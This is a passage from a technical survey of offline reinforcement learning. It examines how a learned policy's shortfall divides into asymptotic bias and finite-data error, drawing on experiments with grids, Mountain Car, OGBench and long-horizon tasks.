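The algorithm applies the penalty once for every tuple it processes, so a state that is rare in the data receives little of it and a missing state receives none. But rare states have the least reliable estimates. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount to help less when the data are uneven, and confirmed this on random 4 × 4 grids with 400 independently drawn tuples. An ordinary penalty on squared weights also helped less when the data were uneven, even though it does not depend on how often a state occurs.

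Both methods helped most with small datasets. They also helped more when the data came from trajectories that moved slowly between states and so represented the whole grid poorly.

### Choosing what to fit

A function approximator also determines which states share data, but less rigidly than merging does. On the original grid, a function that depends strongly on the column and only weakly on the row would get most of the benefit of merging the states in each column, and it could still fit the effect of a row that turned out to matter.

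François-Lavet and colleagues repeated their 50 random tasks with a neural network trained by Q-learning in place of the plug-in method. The network's returns fell less than the plug-in method's when there were few trajectories, and the two performed equally well when there were many. The network therefore reduced the finite-data error in these tasks without adding noticeable bias, though using long histories still led to more overfitting than using short ones. Because training is random, the network's returns also varied between runs, however large the datasets were. Averaging the recommendations of several networks reduced this variation.

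Whether to fit a model or a value function depends on which has the simpler structure. François-Lavet and colleagues give two examples. In a labyrinth, an agent can learn from a few tuples that walls block movement, then find a policy by planning. For an agent that crosses a road full of random events, the best policy may be to walk forward unless something appears in front of it. That rule is easy to represent directly, while a model would have to predict all the events.

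The wrong kind of compression can raise both terms. A network trained to reconstruct camera images may keep the colour of other cars, which is irrelevant to driving but gives the learner more chances to overfit. It may also drop a crucial object that fills few pixels, which adds bias.

### Adding information instead of restricting the learner

Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, consider a learner that faces a series of related tasks. It estimates the transition probabilities of each new task as

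$$\alpha\,P^{\text{prior}}+(1-\alpha)\,\widehat T,$$

where $P^{\text{prior}}$ is the average over earlier tasks and $\widehat T$ is the observed frequency in the new one. In a random MDP with ten states, giving more weight to an accurate prior lowered the loss and raised the best training discount factor. Better estimates thus reduced the error from sampling and also made it less necessary to accept bias from a short horizon.

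A fixed $\alpha$ would leave a bias if the prior were slightly wrong for the new task, so Khetarpal and colleagues lower $\alpha$ as data accumulate. If each task's transition probabilities lie within $\sigma$ of the average and the learner has seen many tasks, they set $\alpha=1/(\sigma^2m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of samples per state-action pair. With $\sigma=0.1$, the prior's weight is 0.99 after one sample per pair, 0.5 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

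A designer can also keep more history or raise $\Gamma$ towards $\gamma$ as $N$ grows. A learner that follows such a rule may have no asymptotic bias, because with unlimited data it uses the full state and the true discount factor. Any loss from its short horizon at a given $N$ then counts as finite-data error.

On the grid where right-hand exits work half the time, suppose one learner always uses $\Gamma=0.3$, and another uses it for up to 100 samples per pair and then switches to the true discount factor. At 100 samples per pair, both learners return the same policies, so both have a gap of 0.031. The first learner's gap consists of a bias of 0.05 and a finite-data error of −0.019, while the second's consists of a bias of zero and a finite-data error of 0.031.

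## Can the two terms be measured, and which is larger in practice?

We can measure the finite-data error with a simulator. We draw many independent datasets of the same size, run the algorithm on each, and run each resulting policy in the simulator to find its true return. We do the same with one very large dataset, which stands in for $D_\infty$. The finite-data error is the return of the policy learned from the very large dataset minus the average return of the policies learned from the smaller ones.

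Measuring the asymptotic bias also requires $V^*$. Value iteration can compute $V^*$ in a small task, but $V^*$ is usually unknown in a large one. Any policy that beats the limit policy still gives a lower bound on the bias. If a hand-written controller's return is 5 higher than the limit policy's, the bias is at least 5.

### Eighty datasets at each size

*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (Duan and Wainwright, 2024) applied this procedure to Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to climb the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the action is a force between −1 and 1. Random noise disturbs every move. The datasets consist of independent tuples whose state-action pairs are drawn uniformly from the whole range, so the sampling density has full support.

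Duan and Wainwright used fitted Q-iteration with linear functions of 3,000 features and a discount factor of 0.97. They trained on 80 datasets at each of 11 sizes, from 36,315 to 442,413 tuples, and ran every learned policy 30 times from each of 1,000 starting positions. The reference policy came from a single dataset of 6.4 million tuples. They note that this policy may not be optimal, because the function class may not contain $Q^*$. The experiment therefore measures the finite-data error but not the bias.

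The error fell with a slope close to −1 on logarithmic axes over the six largest dataset sizes (95% confidence interval −1.084 to −0.905). Quadrupling the data therefore cut the error to about a quarter, whereas the usual $1/\sqrt N$ rate would halve it.

The reference policy also has sampling error, which could distort the slope. If the true rate were $1/\sqrt N$, the reference would typically have about 26% as much error as the policies from the largest datasets. Subtracting the reference's error would turn a slope of −0.5 into about −0.62, which is still far outside the interval. The size of the reference dataset therefore doesn't explain the fast rate.

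### Why the error falls like 1/N

The fast rates of Hu and colleagues rely on the best action being clearly better than the next best in most states. This condition fails with a continuous range of forces, because there is always another force almost as good as the best one. Duan and Wainwright instead rely on stability, meaning that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in where the agent goes.

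Let $f$ be the fitted value function and $\pi_D$ its greedy policy. The performance-difference lemma gives

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_D}(s_0)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_D}}\Big)\big[\mathcal{B}f-f\big].$$

The usual analysis bounds the two averages separately, which gives a loss bound of the same order as the Bellman error, $\varepsilon$. Duan and Wainwright bound the difference between the averages. In a stable task, a Bellman error of order $\varepsilon$ changes the policy, and therefore its occupancy, by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so this difference is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the loss shrinks like $1/N$.

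In one of their examples, an action is a point in a disc, and its value increases steadily in one direction. The best action is the point on the edge in that direction. If the learner's direction is wrong by an angle $\theta$, it loses a fraction $1-\cos\theta\approx\theta^2/2$ of the action's best possible contribution. An error of 0.1 radians means a loss of about 0.5%, and halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter of that.

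The theorem needs two conditions near $Q^*$. Applying the Bellman operator must not enlarge an error by more than a constant factor. When an error changes the policy at one step, expected values at later steps must change at most in proportion to that error. The tasks behind the $1/\sqrt N$ lower bounds violate the second condition, because tiny policy changes in these tasks lead to very different states.

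For fitted Q-iteration with $d$ features over $H$ steps, the resulting bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^3/N$, up to logarithms. It applies only when $N$ is at least of order $d^2H^3$. With 3,000 features, $d^2$ alone is 9 million, about 20 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. The theory therefore explains the slope, but probably not why the slope appears with such small datasets.

A slope of −1 does not show that the bias is zero. Suppose that in the disc example the direction is still wrong by 0.3 radians with unlimited data, and that sampling adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The bias is then about 4.5%, while the finite-data error averages only about 0.5% and still falls like $1/N$.

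The finite-data error is also harder to measure in this case. A random error can move the direction either towards the best one or away from it, so the loss varies by about 3 percentage points between datasets. With 80 datasets, the average loss has a standard error of about 0.33 points, which is two-thirds of the quantity we want to measure.

### When there is only a log

Without a simulator, we can still create smaller datasets by sampling from the log. But we have to estimate each policy's return from data that another policy collected, a problem called off-policy evaluation.

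The corresponding problem in supervised learning is easy. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a classifier's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complex the classifier is. Jiang and Xie show that importance sampling gives reinforcement learning a similar test, but at a much higher price. Let $C_A$ be the largest ratio between an action's probability under the evaluated policy and its probability under the logging policy. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated return is at most of order

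$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_A^{\,H}\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and we want to evaluate a deterministic policy. Then $C_A^H=2^{20}$, or about a million. A recorded trajectory counts only if all 20 of its actions match the deterministic policy's. With 10,000 trajectories, the chance that even one matches is below 1%, so the estimate is nearly always zero.

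This happens even in a task with a single state, where the log contains about 100,000 trials of each action and there is little doubt about any policy's return. Importance sampling compares whole trajectories and does not use the fact that they pass through the same state. It works better for policies close to the logging policy. If the ratio is at most 1.05 at each step, the factor over 20 steps is at most about 2.7. The method cannot evaluate a multi-step policy from independent tuples.

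Model-based and fitted evaluation avoid the exponential factor but have biases of their own. Suppose we evaluate "always right" on the original grid with a fresh dataset of one tuple per state-action pair. In a quarter of datasets, the attempt to leave from the middle of the right-hand column succeeds, and the plug-in estimate is 2.989. In the rest, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.747, while the true return is 1.419.

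More data removes this bias, but not the bias from a poorly chosen function class. An evaluator that uses the same class as the learner may also repeat the learner's mistakes. We can't simply check the Bellman error instead, because of the double-sampling problem.

Doubly robust estimation combines importance sampling with a fitted value function $f$. Write $\pi_b$ for the logging policy. Starting from $\hat v_H=0$ after the last step and working backwards, it computes

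$$\hat v_t=f(s_t,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The estimated return is the average of $\hat v_0$ over trajectories. If we know the logging probabilities and fit $f$ on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if $f$ is wrong. If $f$ is correct, the term in the large brackets averages to zero, so errors in the logging probabilities don't bias the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because either condition is enough to prevent bias.

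The gain can be large. Suppose the single-state task gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, with no discounting, so that always taking the first action returns 20. With 10,000 trajectories, the importance-sampling estimate has a standard deviation of about 205. The doubly robust estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.07 if $f$ is 0.01 too high for the first action at the last step and correct everywhere else, and about 7 if $f$ is 1 too high there. Because the large weights still multiply any error in $f$, Jiang and Xie group this method with others that have the same basic dependence on the horizon.

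### Choosing between candidates

In practice, the question is often only which of several trained value functions to use. This can still be hard, because the lower bound by Foster and colleagues applies even when there are only two candidates and one of them is correct.

The 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang, which requires stronger coverage, compares candidates two at a time. It puts state-action pairs in the same group if each candidate assigns them equal values, then averages the Bellman targets within each group. A correct candidate matches these averages apart from sampling error.

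We can apply this to the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, where minimising the squared residual led to the wrong choice. Suppose there are a million copies each of states B and C, so no state recurs. The true function gives every copy of B a value of 1, and the wrong one gives 0.884. All copies of B fall into one group, whose average reward is 1, so the wrong function fails the test.

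In 2025 Jiang and co-authors applied the same pairwise idea to choosing a value function for a given policy, using a small linear fit instead of the groups. Both methods' guarantees assume that one candidate is correct. If none is, grouping can distort the transitions the way merging states does, and the selected candidate may not be the best one. Even a perfect selector would not measure the asymptotic bias, because the best of five candidates can be far from optimal.

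### Neural networks and returns that stop rising

The neural network experiments described below do not measure both terms separately. On long tasks with very large datasets, they suggest that most of the gap comes from asymptotic bias, part of which may come from incomplete optimisation. At ordinary dataset sizes, some results are equally consistent with a large finite-data error.

One reason for the uncertainty is the computing time that repeated runs require. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a single run took four to six hours on one GPU, so repeating Duan and Wainwright's design of 880 runs would take about 4,400 GPU-hours. Experimenters usually train a few networks with different random seeds on one fixed dataset, which measures the randomness of training but does not average over datasets.

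With continuous actions, a learner can't compare every action, so it usually trains a second network to output actions that the value function rates highly, a step called policy extraction. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared how different algorithmic choices scale with data. It found that performance was often limited by the extraction objective and by how well the policy generalised to the states it encountered when deployed, rather than by the value function.

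These two limits can belong to different terms. Many extraction objectives include a proximal penalty, which biases the policy even if the value function is exact. Suppose an action $a$ has value $-(a-1)^2$, the recorded actions average 0, and training maximizes this value minus the squared distance from the recorded actions. The policy then converges to $a=0.5$, where the value is 0.25 below the optimum, however much data is available.

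Poor generalisation is part of the finite-data error if more data would eventually cover the states the policy meets, and part of the bias if the logging policy never reaches those states.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), also by Park and colleagues, used datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. The returns of many existing methods levelled off well below the maximum. Shortening the horizon substantially improved results on difficult tasks, and the paper's own method, SHARSA, performed best at large dataset sizes.

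We would expect asymptotic bias to produce a plateau, but a very slow decline can look similar. At the $N^{-1/14}$ rate derived by Lin and colleagues, 1,000 times as much data would reduce the error by only 39%. If training stops after a fixed number of updates, the plateau may also reflect incomplete optimisation. The success of shorter horizons suggests that the algorithms cause much of the loss, but it does not show whether the training objective is poor or the algorithms fail to optimise it.

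### Errors that add up over long tasks

Xu and colleagues explain simply why long horizons cause trouble. In an $H$-step task with deterministic transitions and no discounting, the telescoping lemma gives the total error as the sum of the Bellman errors along the path. If these are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, the total after 4,000 steps is typically about 0.63. If they all equal 0.01, it is 40, so a small training loss doesn't guarantee an accurate value.

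A common remedy is to add up the recorded rewards over $n$ steps before using the value estimate, so fewer estimates depend on each other. But the target then includes the effects of the recorded actions, which may be poor. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start by

$$\underbrace{\frac{H}{n}L}_{\text{accumulated Bellman errors}}+\underbrace{\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2H^2\bar A^2}_{\text{effect of recorded actions}},$$

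where $L$ is the mean squared error of the fit to the targets, and $\bar A$ is the average amount by which the recorded actions fall short of the policy's own.

With $H=1{,}000$ and $L=0.01$, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. If $L$ stays the same, ten-step targets reduce it to about 1.3 when each recorded action lowers the return by 0.001 on average, but raise it to about 9 when each lowers it by 0.01. More data of the same kind does not change $\bar A$, so the second part contributes to the asymptotic bias. The first part is harder to classify, because Bellman errors can come from limited data, a restricted function class or incomplete training.

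Xu and colleagues' "combination lock" experiment has no shortage of data. The lock is a row of $H$ states. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other returns it to the first state, and each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the end. The dataset contains every state-action pair and the transitions are deterministic, so the plug-in method could compute every value exactly.

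After a million updates, however, the error of a neural network trained with one-step targets was about 1,000 times larger at $H=4{,}096$ than at $H=512$. This increase must come from the network or its training. In the two-term split, it would count as asymptotic bias, because more data would not reduce it if the number of updates stayed the same.

The experiment measured value errors, not returns, but small errors can matter in this task. With 4,096 states, the correct action in the first state is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097, so an error of 0.02% can reverse the choice.

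64-step targets worked on clean data but failed once the recorded trajectories included some wrong actions. Xu and colleagues' method extends a target past a recorded action only if the network scores that action at least as high as several alternatives. This method had the smallest errors on the corrupted data at every horizon.

*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) shows the same weakness on a 4 × 4 grid. The data contain two imperfect paths, and the best route combines parts of both. Three-step targets undervalue a good first move because the recorded path later incurs a penalty. More copies of the same paths would not correct this, so it is another source of asymptotic bias.

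### Scores on long tasks

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) used OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks, to compare ways of looking several steps ahead. Their own method trains a model to predict the state any chosen number of steps ahead under the learned policy. The long-horizon datasets had 10 million transitions, ten times as many as the others.

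| How the method looks ahead | Success, 50 standard tasks | Success, 25 tasks with noisy data | Success, 25 long-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| Along recorded trajectories | 52% | 23% | 13% |
| Repeated one-step predictions | 45% | 32% | 5% |
| Direct predictions, geometric horizon | 48% | 38% | 16% |
| Direct predictions, any horizon | 55% | 39% | 22% |

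Following recorded trajectories worked well on the standard tasks but much less well with noisy data. In the "scene" task, it succeeded 76% of the time with standard data and 6% with noisy data, while Chung and colleagues' method succeeded 43% and 61% of the time. This fits the bias from poor recorded actions. In the largest humanoid maze, however, following recorded trajectories succeeded 46% of the time and Chung and colleagues' method 10%. They suggest that accurate models are still hard to learn in such large, high-dimensional tasks.

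A success rate of 22% with 10 million transitions leaves a large gap, but these results do not show how much of it comes from each term. Chung and colleagues name both scarce data and limited model capacity as weaknesses of their method. Scarce data would cause finite-data error, and limited capacity would cause asymptotic bias.

Xu and colleagues report OGBench scores that provide a different kind of evidence. They trained an agent on a fixed dataset for a million updates, then let it collect its own data for another million steps while training continued.

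| Task | Transitions in the dataset | Maximum steps per episode | Success after offline training | Success after online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 million | 750 | 93% | 99% |
| Two cubes | 1 million | 500 | 67% | 87% |
| Medium humanoid maze | 2 million | 2,000 | 56% | 86% |
| Three cubes | 3 million | 1,000 | 12% | 54% |
| Giant humanoid maze | 4 million | 4,000 | 10% | 28% |
| Giant ant maze | 1 million | 1,000 | 1% | 87% |

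In the giant ant maze, the same method went from almost complete failure to 87% success after the online phase, so neither the network's size nor the form of the policy made the task impossible. The original dataset may have been too small or lacked important states. But the online phase also doubled the number of updates, so incomplete optimisation could explain part of the improvement. Training for another million updates on the original data would help separate these explanations.

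### Training on an endless stream of data

A fast simulator can come closer to $D_\infty$ by generating new data throughout training, so the learner never has to reuse an example. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a set of simulated robot tasks that produce up to 200,000 steps per second on one GPU. At that speed, a billion steps take under an hour and a half.

They used it to study behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions and ignores rewards. The results therefore do not directly measure the bias of value-based methods, but they show which failures remain when data are practically unlimited.

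Policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time succeeded. The scripted demonstrator follows a plan that the current state does not fully reveal, so a policy that sees only the current state can't copy its behaviour exactly. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator choose a new plan at every step, the difference between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that errors also accumulate faster when a policy acts on each new state.

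Adding the previous 24 states to the policy's input improved its fit to the demonstrations but could make it perform worse. François-Lavet and colleagues found that policies using long histories performed worse when data were scarce. With the 24 added states, the problem remained even with unlimited data, so it can't be ordinary overfitting.

Rescaling the inputs also changed success rates substantially, although it barely changed the information in them or the training errors. The demonstrations follow narrow paths, and a policy that drifts off them reaches states that the data rarely contain. Networks with different input scales can behave differently in those states even if they agree on the data. Park and Levine measured each policy's errors on the states it visited, and these errors predicted success better than errors on held-out demonstrations.

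With fixed datasets, they also found cases where more data made the policy slightly worse. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse than those trained on 10,000 from the same distribution. The difference was statistically significant across four independent datasets of each size. The same thing happened with networks four times as large.

This could be negative finite-data error, or it could be an effect of optimisation, because with the same number of updates a learner sees each example in the larger dataset only a fifth as often. Park and Levine suggest that memorising individual demonstrations may help a policy stay close to one of them. We could separate the two explanations by comparing the dataset sizes again with the same number of passes through the data.
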